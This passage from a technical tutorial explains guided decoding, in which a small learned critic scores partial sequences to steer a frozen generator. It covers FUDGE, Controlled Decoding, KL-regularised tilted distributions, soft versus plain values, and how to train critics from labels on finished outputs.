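# Guided decoding with a learned critic: scoring partial sequences to steer a frozen autoregressive generator

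## What guided decoding is and where it came from

Guided decoding is a family of methods for improving a generative model's output without changing the model. "Decoding" means turning a model's probabilities into an actual output. In guided decoding, a second model, usually much smaller, estimates from the unfinished output how good the finished version will be, and that estimate influences what comes next. Most of the research concerns language models, but the same methods work for image generators, robot controllers and recommendation systems that build their output piece by piece.

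### How a generator builds a sequence

An autoregressive generator produces a sequence one token at a time. In text, a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the generator assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a decoding procedure picks one, and the process repeats until an end marker comes up. The unfinished sequence at any moment (the prompt plus the tokens so far) is the prefix. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step:

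$$P(x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})$$

Greedy decoding takes the most probable next token, while sampling draws one at random according to the model's probabilities. Beam search keeps several prefixes, extends them all and retains the most probable results. *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search* (2021) points out that these standard procedures all rely on likelihood, which need not match the quality the user cares about.

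As a running example, suppose we ask a generator how many two-digit numbers are divisible by 3 or by 5. The right answer is 42, because there are 30 multiples of 3 and 18 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers are multiples of both. Suppose the generator has written "There are 30 multiples of 3 and 18 multiples of 5", and the next token will be either "so" (probability 0.6), which usually leads to a total of 48, or "but" (probability 0.4), which usually leads to a remark about double counting. All later tokens depend on this one, and ordinary sampling never deletes it. *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment* (2025) formalises decoding as a series of such irrevocable choices.

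A language model can still write "wait, that counts some numbers twice", and models trained to reason at length often do. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much this repairs in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*. They took correct write-ups of competition mathematics problems, cut the sentences that gave away the answer, and changed the remaining mentions of it by 1 or by 10. They then gave the text back to the model as its own first step of reasoning. One 7-billion-parameter model reached the right answer 94.8% of the time from the unaltered text and 28.5% of the time from the altered one. For a second model the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%. These were small models, and a wrong number inside an otherwise finished solution is probably harder to catch than an ordinary slip. But even without tampering, final accuracy was on average 40% lower when the first step implied a wrong answer.

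Accounts differ on how errors build up after that. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough model, with constants not fitted to data, in which every earlier error raises the chance of failure at later steps, so that this chance grows geometrically with the number of steps. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) rejects the simpler picture of equal, independent risk at every token, arguing that later tokens routinely correct earlier ones and that a small share of key tokens largely determines the result. If that is right, guidance matters a great deal at a few points in a sequence and hardly at all elsewhere.

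### Scoring an unfinished answer

In the example, a checker can mark the final answer right or wrong. Such a mark, or any quality score that applies only to a finished sequence, is an outcome label. The words "so" and "but" have no labels of their own. One can estimate their value indirectly by letting the generator finish each prefix several times and counting how many of these completions, called rollouts, are correct. Suppose 2 in 10 rollouts are correct after "so" and 8 in 10 after "but".

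That took twenty complete solutions to inform the choice of one token. A critic is a model trained to predict the result from the prefix in a single pass. The generator stays frozen, meaning its weights do not change.

Best-of-N is a much simpler alternative to any such scheme. It generates N complete outputs, scores them all and keeps the best, so it needs no scores for prefixes. The generator in the example is right 44% of the time (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8), and with a perfect checker the best of four attempts would be right about 90% of the time. But best-of-N generates every solution in full, including those that went wrong in the first line. Liao and colleagues reduced this waste by sampling 64 openings of 512 tokens each, scoring them with a process reward model (a critic that scores the separate steps of a written solution), and continuing only the highest-scoring ones. A majority vote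 over the resulting solutions matched the accuracy of a vote over all 64, with up to 70% less computation.

Guidance changes how likely each output is, and KL divergence measures the size of the change. If $P$ is the generator's own distribution over outputs and $\pi$ is the guided one, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P)=\sum_{y}\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{P(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the guided and original distributions agree, and it grows as guidance favours outputs that the generator would rarely have produced. Keeping it small matters because the critic covers only one aspect of quality, and imperfectly, whereas the generator's probabilities also reflect grammar, relevance and everything else it learned. Searching only for the highest reward can lead to unnatural text that the reward model overrates, and *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) gives this as its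 reason for staying near the original distribution. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) use KL divergence as a stand-in for damage to the model's other abilities, and they concentrate on values below 10 because they regard larger ones as a sign of overfitting to the reward. Best-of-N stays close to the generator by this measure, with a KL divergence of at most $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which is about 0.6 for four samples and 3.2 for 64.

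### Three decisions in every system

The designer of a guided decoder has to decide how to train the critic, when to consult it, and how to use its score. The training data may be rollouts from the generator or an existing collection of labelled texts. The decoder may consult the critic for every candidate token, or only after a block, meaning a run of tokens such as a sentence or a step of a proof. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, classifies methods by this distinction. The decoder can use the score to shift the probabilities of the next token, choose among several blocks, select which of many parallel prefixes to copy and which to drop, or determine when to return to an earlier point.

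These decisions are largely independent. Mudgal and colleagues trained critics in two ways and used them in two ways, giving four systems to compare. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026), about systems that recommend products or media, lists nearly the same decisions: the form of the reward model, how to train it without disturbing the generator, and how its score enters the beam search. A poor result for a complete system is therefore weak evidence of which part was at fault, since a good critic can look useless if the decoder applies it at the wrong moments.

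### Why leave the generator alone

An alternative to guided decoding is to retrain the generator to produce better outputs unaided, but one clear drawback is cost. A team that can afford to fine-tune a model with 1 or 7 billion parameters often can't afford to fine-tune one with 70 billion, so *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains the small model and uses it to steer the large one.

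Sometimes retraining is impossible because someone else owns the weights, a case that *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) singles out. Token-level guidance needs only the generator's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities, and not its weights. Some services do not provide logits, however, and when an interface returns only finished text, best-of-N is almost the only option.

Objectives also change, and there may be several at once. Retraining fixes one compromise between them in the weights. Mudgal and colleagues combined critics for different rewards during generation, without further training, and could change the balance with each request. In *Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations*, Chang, Cohen and Sung (2023) add that if every application uses the same unmodified model, the operator can pool their traffic and keep the hardware busier.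 They grant that fine-tuning methods that train only a small set of extra weights now offer something similar, which weakens this argument.

Finally, a critic can be reused with a different generator. Mudgal and colleagues found that a critic trained for only one generator also improved the outputs of another. However, running the critic adds computation every time the system generates anything, whereas retraining the generator adds computation only once.

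### Early work in translation

The idea took shape in 2017, when the generators were recurrent networks for translation and dialogue. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017), in *Learning to Decode for Future Success*, trained a network $Q$ to predict, from a prefix, a property of the finished sequence. They then ranked candidate tokens by

$$S(y_t)=\log p(y_t\mid X,y_{1:t-1})+\gamma\,Q(X,y_{1:t})$$

where $X$ is the input and $\gamma$ is the guidance strength, the factor that sets how much the critic counts. They compared $Q$ to the critic in actor-critic reinforcement learning, to the network that evaluated positions in the Go program AlphaGo, and to the estimate of remaining cost in the search algorithm A*. Unlike actor-critic training, their method never used the critic to update the generator.

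Li and colleagues reported modest gains on German–English translation. BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human reference translation, rose from 27.9 to 28.3 for their better generator and from 18.9 to 19.7 for a weaker one. In dialogue, where they wanted to favour replies that fit the particular question over stock phrases, they compared scoring prefixes during decoding with reranking finished replies. BLEU was almost the same for short replies (2.13 with prefix scoring and 2.10 with reranking), but the gap was wider for long ones (1.52 against 1.34). Li and colleagues attributed the wider gap to interesting candidates dropping off the beam before they could be reranked. However, plain beam search scored 1.58 on the long replies, so neither method improved BLEU there.

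Later that year, *Decoding with Value Networks for Neural Machine Translation* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2017) also drew on AlphaGo. Its "value network" predicted the BLEU score that a partial translation would reach if the translation model completed it, and beam search combined this prediction with the model's own probabilities. The paper reported significant improvements on several translation tasks. NIPS accepted it, but the published reviews (NIPS, 2017) show that the referees disagreed about the evidence. One thought the baselines were well chosen, while another noted that they scored about 5 BLEU points below the best systems of the time and interpreted one figure as showing that translations improved as the value network's weight decreased.

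The second referee may have been right. Four years later, *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search* compared a wider range of search methods and found that plain beam search was still the best choice for BLEU. BLEU depends on a reference translation that isn't available during decoding, so a critic has to predict the score without it. The alternatives did beat beam search on a quality score that can be computed from the source sentence and the output alone. The paper also notes that value networks are hard to use in practice because they have to score every candidate token at every step, and translation vocabularies often exceed 30,000 tokens.

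### FUDGE

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, gave the approach a cleaner justification. (The name stands for Future Discriminators for Generation.) Suppose the finished text should have some attribute $a$, such as being formal, or being a correct solution. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1},a)\;\propto\;P(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})\;P(a\mid x_{1:i})$$

The generator already supplies the first factor on the right. The second is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, given the prefix up to and including the candidate token. A small classifier can learn this probability from finished texts with yes-or-no labels.

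In the divisibility example, "so" gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and "but" gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Dividing by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. With an exact critic applied at every token, the procedure would sample only correct solutions, in the same relative proportions as the generator alone. Generating complete solutions and discarding the wrong ones would give the same result, but might take thousands of attempts for a rare attribute.

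The critic predicts whether the finished text will have the desired attribute, whereas earlier methods of this kind rewarded tokens that already had it. In one FUDGE sample on the topic of space, the text mentions a "mysterious ship". "Ship" was not on the list of target words, but it led naturally to "Earth", which was.

The critics were small recurrent networks that scored only the generator's 200 highest-ranked tokens, which saved time. Yang and Klein tried them on three tasks. The first was completing couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with GPT-2 Medium. Each added line had to scan, rhyme and end a sentence, and a separate critic handled each requirement. The second task was writing on a given topic, and the third was translating informal Spanish speech into more formal English. The table compares FUDGE with the unguided generator and one rival method per task. The rival for topics is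 PPLM, an earlier method that adjusts the generator's internal activations by gradient steps.

| Task and measure | Generator alone | FUDGE | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couplets: share that pass a rule-based check | 0 | 0.44 | 0.21 (fine-tuned generator) |
| Topic: related words used, from a held-out list | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.48 (PPLM) |
| Translation: estimated formality | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.97 (separate style-transfer model) |
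| Translation: BLEU | 22.03 | 22.18 | 9.63 (separate style-transfer model) |

Human judges also found FUDGE better at staying on topic, marking 74% of its texts as on topic compared with 45% of PPLM's. In the translation rows, FUDGE stayed close to the generator, so it kept the meaning intact while making a small gain in formality. The style-transfer model made nearly everything formal but lost much of the meaning. FUDGE's couplets were less grammatical than the generator's, with the average score falling from 0.52 to 0.44. Shakespeare's own lines passed the couplet check only 45% of the time, which Yang and Klein rightly attribute to the check's limitations.

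The fine-tuned generator's poor results are weak evidence against retraining in general, because Yang and Klein fine-tuned it on GPT-2's own output. In the topic task, they suspected that this had amplified GPT-2's tendency to repeat text.

GPT-2 and recurrent critics are now outdated, but the rule is still used. Mudgal and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no attribute with a numerical reward and showed that FUDGE's way of training a critic, applied to the generator's own outputs, estimates the average future reward from a prefix. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general form of token-level guidance as the generator's log-probability plus a weighted score for the prefix.

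## What the critic should predict

When answers are either right or wrong, the natural target for the critic is the probability that a prefix will lead to a right answer. Numerical rewards make the choice of target harder. One prefix may always lead to a mediocre answer, while another sometimes leads to an excellent answer and sometimes to a useless one. Which prefix should score higher depends on the distribution of outputs we want the decoder to produce.

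### The objective and its solution

Most papers on guided decoding want a high expected reward and a small KL divergence from the generator. For a fixed prompt, let $P(y)$ be the generator's probability of a finished output $y$, $\pi(y)$ the guided decoder's probability, and $r(y)$ the reward. The objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P)$$

The temperature $\beta>0$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes departing from the generator. Developers use the same objective when they retrain language models with reinforcement learning. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, instead study how to sample from the best $\pi$ directly, leaving the generator unchanged.

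*EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising outputs during decoding, derives the best $\pi$ with a little calculus. At the maximum, shifting some probability from one output to another can't raise $J$, so the derivative of $J$ with respect to $\pi(y)$ must be the same for every output. That derivative is $r(y)-\beta\log(\pi(y)/P(y))-\beta$. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for $\pi$ gives

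$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}P(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the tilted distribution. The factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the tilt, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If one output's reward exceeds another's by $\beta$, tilting multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by $e$, or about 2.7. An output that the generator would never produce keeps a probability of zero.

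Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, also writes the objective as

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the KL term depends on the decoder, so any decoder's $J$ is below the maximum by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the tilted distribution. Maximising $J$ is therefore equivalent to minimising this divergence.

### One token at a time

The formula for $\pi^*$ reweights finished outputs, and there are far too many of them to list. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{447}$ sequences of 100 tokens. Fortunately, a decoder that has the right score for each prefix never needs the list. Rohatgi and colleagues give a short proof, which starts from the average tilt over the completions that the generator would write:

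$$W(y_{1:i})=\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\mid y_{1:i}\big]$$

Adding up $\pi^*$ over every way of completing a prefix gives the probability of that prefix under the tilted distribution, $P(y_{1:i})\,W(y_{1:i})/Z$. Dividing this by the same expression for the prefix one token shorter gives the probability of the next token:

$$\pi^*(y_i\mid y_{1:i-1})=P(y_i\mid y_{1:i-1})\,\frac{W(y_{1:i})}{W(y_{1:i-1})}$$

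The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the decoder can multiply each candidate's probability by its $W$, rescale the results to sum to 1, and sample. Over a whole sequence, every $W$ except the last cancels with the denominator of the next step, which leaves a factor of $e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. Sampling one token at a time therefore reproduces the tilted distribution exactly.

The soft value of a prefix is $\beta\log W$. Adding the soft value divided by $\beta$ to a token's log-probability multiplies its probability by $W$. So a critic that predicts soft values works with the usual method of adding a weighted score to the log-probability, with a guidance strength of $1/\beta$.

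The proof assumes that adding a token to a prefix has only one possible result. This assumption fails when a language model calls a tool whose output is random. As Zhang points out, tilting the distribution over whole episodes would also make lucky tool outputs more common, but a decoder can't influence those outputs. In this case, the critic has to average the soft value over the tool's possible outputs.

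### Three different predictions

Papers use "value function" for at least three quantities:

$$V(y_{1:i})=\mathbb{E}_P[r(y)\mid y_{1:i}]$$

$$V_{\text{soft}}(y_{1:i})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{r(y)/\beta}\mid y_{1:i}]$$

$$V_{\max}(y_{1:i})=\max_{y_{i+1:n}} r(y)$$

The value $V$ is the average reward if the generator completes the prefix unguided. Controlled Decoding (Mudgal and colleagues) and *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (2024) both guide with $V$. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) want the critic to predict $V_{\max}$, the reward of the best possible completion. The soft value lies between $V$ and $V_{\max}$. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that it approaches $V$ when $\beta$ is large and $V_{\max}$ when $\beta$ is close to zero.

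Suppose the first token is A or B, and the generator picks each with probability 0.5. A always leads to a reward of 0.5. B leads to a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6, depending on the next token. Let $\beta$ be 0.25, so the guidance strength is 4.

The average tilt is $e^{2}\approx7.4$ after A and $0.4\,e^{4}+0.6\approx22.4$ after B. The generator gives A and B equal probability, so soft-value guidance picks B with probability 22.4/(7.4 + 22.4), or about 0.75. Guidance with plain values picks B with probability $e^{1.6}/(e^{2}+e^{1.6})$, or about 0.40, because B's value is 0.4 and A's is 0.5. The table also includes results for the best-completion score, used in the same formula. All three scores agree on the token after B because that token finishes the output, and guidance raises the chance of success there from 0.4 to 0.97.

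| Critic's prediction | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of picking B | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (generator alone) | – | – | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Value | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Soft value | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Best completion | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.02 | 0.66 |

Soft-value guidance has the highest $J$, as it must. Best-completion guidance gets more reward, but its larger KL penalty outweighs the gain. The order of A and B also depends on the temperature. When $\beta$ is above about 1.23, departing from the generator is penalized so heavily that the soft value of B falls below that of A.

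A critic trained to predict soft values at one temperature is therefore wrong at another. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training the critic to predict the whole distribution of rewards that may follow a prefix. The decoder can then use that distribution to compute the soft value at any $\beta$.

What the critic should predict depends on the objective. In *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026) maximise the chance that an output passes a check, while requiring minimum levels of diversity and plausibility under the generator. Their best decoder also uses the logarithm of a sum of exponentials over completions rather than an ordinary average, but the sum weights the completions differently.

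### What Controlled Decoding optimises

Plain values are not simply a mistake, because they solve a different problem. In Mudgal and colleagues' formulation, the decoder chooses a distribution $\pi$ for the next token alone, so as to maximise

$$\lambda\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[V(y_{1:i},z)\big]-V(y_{1:i})\Big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{1:i})\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid y_{1:i})\big)$$

Here $z$ is the next token and $\lambda$ is the guidance strength. The expression in large brackets is the expected gain in value from choosing that token. Their Theorem 2.1 states that the unique solution is

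$$\pi(z\mid y_{1:i})\;\propto\;P(z\mid y_{1:i})\,e^{\lambda V(y_{1:i},z)}$$

This is the best way to choose one token if the unguided generator writes everything after it. But the decoder keeps using the critic for later tokens. In the example, the generator succeeds 40% of the time after B on its own, whereas the guided decoder succeeds 97% of the time. The rule passes over B because its value of 0.4 reflects only the unguided success rate.

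Zhang's analysis lets us calculate the size of the error. Each step of the tokenwise rule has its own normalising constant, and multiplying the steps gives the tilted distribution only if the product of these constants is the same for every output. Measured relative to the current prefix's value, the constant for the token after A is 1, since nothing is left to decide, and the constant for the token after B is about 4.5. The tilted distribution favours B over A by odds of 3.04, but the tokenwise rule gives odds of 0.67, which is too low by the same factor of 4.5.

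Stronger guidance doesn't fix this. In the A/B example, plain values do best at a strength of about 4, and even then the expected reward is no higher than 0.69. As the strength grows further, the decoder settles on A and the expected reward falls to 0.5. Soft values keep an advantage even at equal KL divergence. A tilted distribution whose temperature is raised until its KL divergence is also 0.33 has an expected reward of 0.73.

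Zhou and colleagues use a more extreme example of the same kind. One branch always gives a reward of 0.1, while the other has a 5% chance of giving 1 and otherwise gives 0. As guidance gets stronger, decoding with plain values ends up taking the 0.1 branch every time, while decoding with soft values ends up reaching the reward of 1.

Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their tokenwise problem is more restrictive than the problem for whole sequences. They still compare methods by expected reward and KL divergence over whole sequences, and they note that this favours methods built for that objective. Their rule is a reasonable approximation when the outcomes after each prefix vary little, because the average is then close to the soft value.

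### The case for the best completion

Rashid and colleagues object to plain values for another reason. In their example, one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and a rival prefix always leads to 4. The values are 0 and 4, so the critic scores the rival higher, even though only the first prefix can lead to a reward of 6. They conclude that a critic's score should not depend on the generator, since the generator is what we are trying to improve. They train their critic to give each prefix the same score as its best one-token extension. If this holds at every step, the score of any prefix equals the reward of its best completion.

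The example is a good argument against plain values, but it doesn't show that the critic should ignore the generator. The soft value depends on the generator too, and it ranks the two prefixes correctly whenever $\beta$ is below about 2.9. Ignoring the generator can also lower the expected reward. Suppose that in the A/B example B succeeded only once in a million times. Its best completion would still have a reward of 1, so the decoder would still pick B 88% of the time, and would almost always fail when it did. The expected reward would be about 0.06, compared with 0.25 for the generator alone. A much higher guidance strength would make the decoder produce the rare success, but at a KL divergence of about 14.

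The problem is worse for right-or-wrong answers. In the divisibility example, a solution can recover from "so" by noticing the double counting a sentence later. The best completion is therefore correct after either word, so both words get a score of 1. A critic that perfectly predicted the best completion's score would give almost no guidance on such questions.

Rashid and colleagues' critic did much better than Controlled Decoding. On summaries of Reddit posts, its average reward was 2.05, compared with 1.15 for Controlled Decoding and 0.98 for the generator alone. On dialogue, the figures were 1.80, 1.24 and 1.18. These averages come from 100 and 50 samples, respectively, with standard errors of 0.12 to 0.18. The results are better evidence for the complete system than for predicting the best completion, because the new critic also had a different architecture and learned from human preference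 data instead of rollouts.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

The distinction between value and soft value disappears if the tilt is itself a 0/1 reward. Suppose the target is the generator's distribution restricted to correct outputs, $\pi^*(y)\propto P(y)\,r(y)$, where $r(y)$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. The single-token derivation works for any nonnegative tilt, so each candidate should be weighted by the average of $r$ over its completions. This average is the value $V$. Because $r$ is 0 or 1, it is also the probability of success, as *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) notes for a reward that marks outputs as safe or unsafe. The corresponding soft value is $\beta\log V$, and dividing by $\beta$ and exponentiating gives $V$ again. Both forms give Yang and Klein's rule in FUDGE.

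The way the value enters the formula matters, though. FUDGE multiplies by the value, whereas Theorem 2.1 multiplies by its exponential. If the target uses the tilt $e^{r/\beta}$ with a 0/1 reward, wrong outputs keep some weight, and a prefix with a chance of success $p$ should get the factor

$$W=1+p\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)$$

When $\beta$ is small, soft-value guidance weights each prefix nearly in proportion to its chance of success, $p$. In the divisibility example, "so" has a 0.2 chance of success and "but" has 0.8. At $\beta=0.1$, the setting that Zhou and colleagues used in most of their experiments, soft-value guidance multiplies the odds in favour of "but" by 4, while the exponential of the plain value multiplies them by $e^{6}$, or about 400. When success is rare, the plain value has the weaker effect. Between prefixes with chances of 1% and 2%, soft-value guidance multiplies the odds in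 favour of the better one by 2, and the exponential of the plain value multiplies them by only 1.1. So the plain-value rule favours the better option most strongly where both options are already fairly good.

This may help explain the results of Zhou and colleagues, who used a 1-billion-parameter critic to guide two 8-billion-parameter Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems. In all four comparisons, soft-value guidance had less than half the KL divergence of Controlled Decoding (2.7 to 8.7, compared with 6.4 to 26.8), and its accuracy was 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points higher. But their critic also had a different loss function and a second round of training, and in separate tests each of these changes improved accuracy by about 1 to 2 points. The soft value may therefore account for little of the accuracy gain. The difference in KL divergence is larger, and on validation problems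 soft-value guidance kept a better trade-off between accuracy and KL divergence as the guidance strength varied.

### How a good critic saves work

A decoder can also sample from the tilted distribution without a critic, by accepting each finished output with a probability proportional to its tilt. Rohatgi and colleagues compare the costs with and without a critic using two quantities, both called coverage. For a whole sequence, coverage is

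$$C_{\text{seq}}=\max_{y}\frac{\pi^*(y)}{P(y)}$$

and for a single step it is

$$C_{\text{step}}=\max_{i,\,y_{1:i}}\frac{\pi^*(y_i\mid y_{1:i-1})}{P(y_i\mid y_{1:i-1})}$$

Let $C_{\text{seq}}$ be the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any complete output the generator could produce, and let $C_{\text{step}}$ be the same quantity for a single next token. Accepting or rejecting complete outputs takes computation proportional to $C_{\text{seq}}$. With an exact critic, the decoder can accept or reject one token at a time, which takes computation roughly proportional to $C_{\text{step}}$ times the number of steps. If there are only a few possible tokens, the decoder can score them all instead.

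Suppose each token is a fair coin toss, and only 20 heads in a row count as a success. The generator produces such a sequence with probability $2^{-20}$, so blind sampling needs about a million attempts on average ($C_{\text{seq}}=2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$). An exact critic gives a prefix of $i$ heads the value $2^{-(20-i)}$ and any prefix containing tails the value 0. Guided sampling therefore chooses heads every time and finishes in 20 steps. Each step doubles the probability of heads from 0.5 to 1, so $C_{\text{step}}$ is 2.

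Guided decoding takes exponentially less computation because the probability ratio for a whole sequence is the product of the ratios for its steps. Twenty factors of 2 multiply to about a million, but the guided decoder handles them one at a time. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm without scores for prefixes needs a similar amount of computation to one that accepts or rejects complete outputs.

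This saving is small for some problems. In the divisibility example the generator is right 44% of the time, so $C_{\text{seq}}$ is only 1/0.44, or about 2.3, and generating a few complete solutions is enough. The saving is also small when success depends on a single unlikely token, such as a one-token password, because the per-step coverage is then as large as the whole-sequence coverage.

### Why the exact score is out of reach

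All this assumes a critic that returns the true value or soft value of every prefix. Computing either exactly means averaging over every possible completion, and the number of completions grows exponentially with the remaining length. Some problems, like the coin example, have enough structure for a shortcut, but Rohatgi and colleagues note that computing the value is intractable in general. *Collab* (2025), which combines several language models during decoding, likewise describes the optimal token-level value as "unavailable in practice".

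Estimating the value from rollouts can take as much computation as the search the critic was meant to avoid. After one head, the true chance of getting 20 heads in a row is $2^{-19}$, so we would need about half a million rollouts on average to see one success. A few thousand rollouts would probably include no successes, and a model fitted to them would predict a value of zero for every prefix. Soft values are also hard to estimate at low temperatures, because a few rare, excellent completions can supply nearly all of the average tilt, and a small set of rollouts may miss them. Every critic used in practice is therefore an approximation, either a model fitted to a limited number of labelled outputs or a hand-made measure of progress.

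## Training a critic when only finished outputs are labelled

A real critic has to learn its scores from examples, and the labels apply only to finished outputs. The simplest recipe is to sample complete outputs from the generator, label each one once, copy the label to every prefix of that output, and train the critic to predict the copied label from the prefix. Yang and Klein trained FUDGE's classifiers this way. For numerical rewards, Mudgal and colleagues minimised the squared error

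$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t}\big(V_\theta(y_{1:t})-r(y)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $V_\theta(y_{1:t})$ is the critic's prediction after $t$ tokens and $\theta$ stands for its weights. A labelled output of 500 tokens therefore provides 500 training examples.

### Why copied labels are right on average

Many of the copied labels look wrong. In the divisibility example, a solution may continue with "so", start working towards the wrong answer of 48, and then correct the double counting. Because the final answer is correct, the prefix ending in "so" gets a label of 1, even though it usually leads to a wrong answer.

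These labels do no harm on average. Suppose the generator completes one prefix 100 times and succeeds 30 times. The critic can't know which completion will follow, so it has to give the prefix a single score $v$ for all 100. Its total squared error is

$$30(1-v)^2+70v^2=100(v-0.3)^2+21$$

The error is lowest at $v=0.30$, the success rate. The remaining error of 21 comes from the randomness of the completions, and no critic can remove it.

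Mudgal and colleagues prove the general version. When we expand the square in the loss, the label affects the gradient only through its product with the critic's prediction. The label's average over the generator's completions is the true value of the prefix. Training on copied labels therefore has the same expected gradient as training on true values, and under some technical assumptions it converges to the same critic.

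The same argument works for the soft value. If we copy $e^{r/\beta}$ instead of $r$, the best prediction is the average tilt $W$. This change isn't needed for right-or-wrong answers, because the chance of success alone determines the soft value at every temperature.

### What the recipe needs

The completions have to come from the generator that the critic will guide. If people wrote the training solutions and recovered from "so" 60% of the time, the critic would learn a value of 0.6 instead of the generator's true value of 0.2. The prefixes can come from anywhere, because a prefix's average label depends only on what completes it. Prefixes from other sources can even help, since guided decoding reaches prefixes that the unguided generator would rarely produce.

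For the same reason, a critic goes out of date when its generator changes. *TEMPO* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) copies each output's right-or-wrong label to all of its tokens and trains the critic with squared loss, but it also keeps retraining the generator. It therefore retrains the critic periodically on labelled problems so that the critic's scores don't drift away from true correctness. Freezing the generator avoids this drift, unless the operator later replaces it with another model.

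The recipe also needs a lot of data. With a success rate of 0.3, estimating the value of one prefix to within about 0.05 takes around 100 rollouts. But a long prefix almost never occurs twice, so the training set usually contains just one label for it, and the critic has to average over similar prefixes. It must be expressive enough to distinguish prefixes that lead to different results, but not so flexible that it memorises the individual labels and predicts 0 or 1 for each training prefix instead of an average.

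Mudgal and colleagues' results show the effect of noisy labels. In one test, they used response length as the reward and compared two critics' predictions of it for finished responses. The critic trained on copied labels made much noisier predictions than the one trained on bootstrapped targets, which come from the critic's own predictions one token later. In another test, a reward model agreed with human preferences 70.9% of the time, while a critic trained on copies of its scores agreed 62.9% of the time. Bootstrapping raised the critic's agreement only slightly, to 63.1%.

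### Squared loss or classification

For right-or-wrong labels, the critic can instead output a probability and minimise cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. For the prefix with 30 successes in 100 rollouts, this loss is $-30\log v-70\log(1-v)$, which is also smallest at $v=0.30$. With unlimited data, both losses would give the same critic.

Squared loss and cross-entropy differ in which errors they penalise most. Suppose a prefix has a 2% chance of success and the critic predicts 0.1%. Squared loss penalises this as much as predicting 51.9% when the truth is 50%, because both predictions are off by 1.9 percentage points. Cross-entropy penalises the first error more than fifty times as heavily as the second. It is probably the better choice when the decoder multiplies token probabilities by the critic's score, as FUDGE does, because predicting 0.1% for a 2% chance makes a token's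 weight 20 times too small.

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) chose classification because earlier research found that it led to better decisions, but they didn't test the choice themselves. Zhou and colleagues' accuracy gain from changing their loss function provides some direct support. For continuous rewards, Wang and colleagues suggest dividing the range into intervals and training the critic to predict the probability that the reward will fall into each one. The value is then the average reward under the predicted distribution.

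### The Value-Guided Search dataset

Wang and colleagues published their complete recipe. They started with OpenR1-Math, a collection of 94,000 math problems, and removed multiple-choice questions, multi-part questions, and any whose answers software couldn't check reliably, which left about 50,000 problems.

For each problem, they generated 14 partial solutions using four DeepSeek models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They cut each one at four random points and had the smallest model complete the solution from every cut. This gave 56 completions per problem, each labelled correct, incorrect, or incomplete if it reached the length limit. They then dropped the problems on which all 56 completions had failed. The resulting dataset has 45,000 problems and 2.5 million labelled completions, totalling more than 30 billion tokens.

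The four models supply a variety of prefixes, but a single model writes all the completions, so every label is a sample of that model's chance of success. If $x$ is the problem, $y$ the text before the cut, $z$ the completion and $\kappa$ its label, the loss for one example is

$$-\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{h}\log f_\theta(\kappa\mid x,y,z_{1:h})$$

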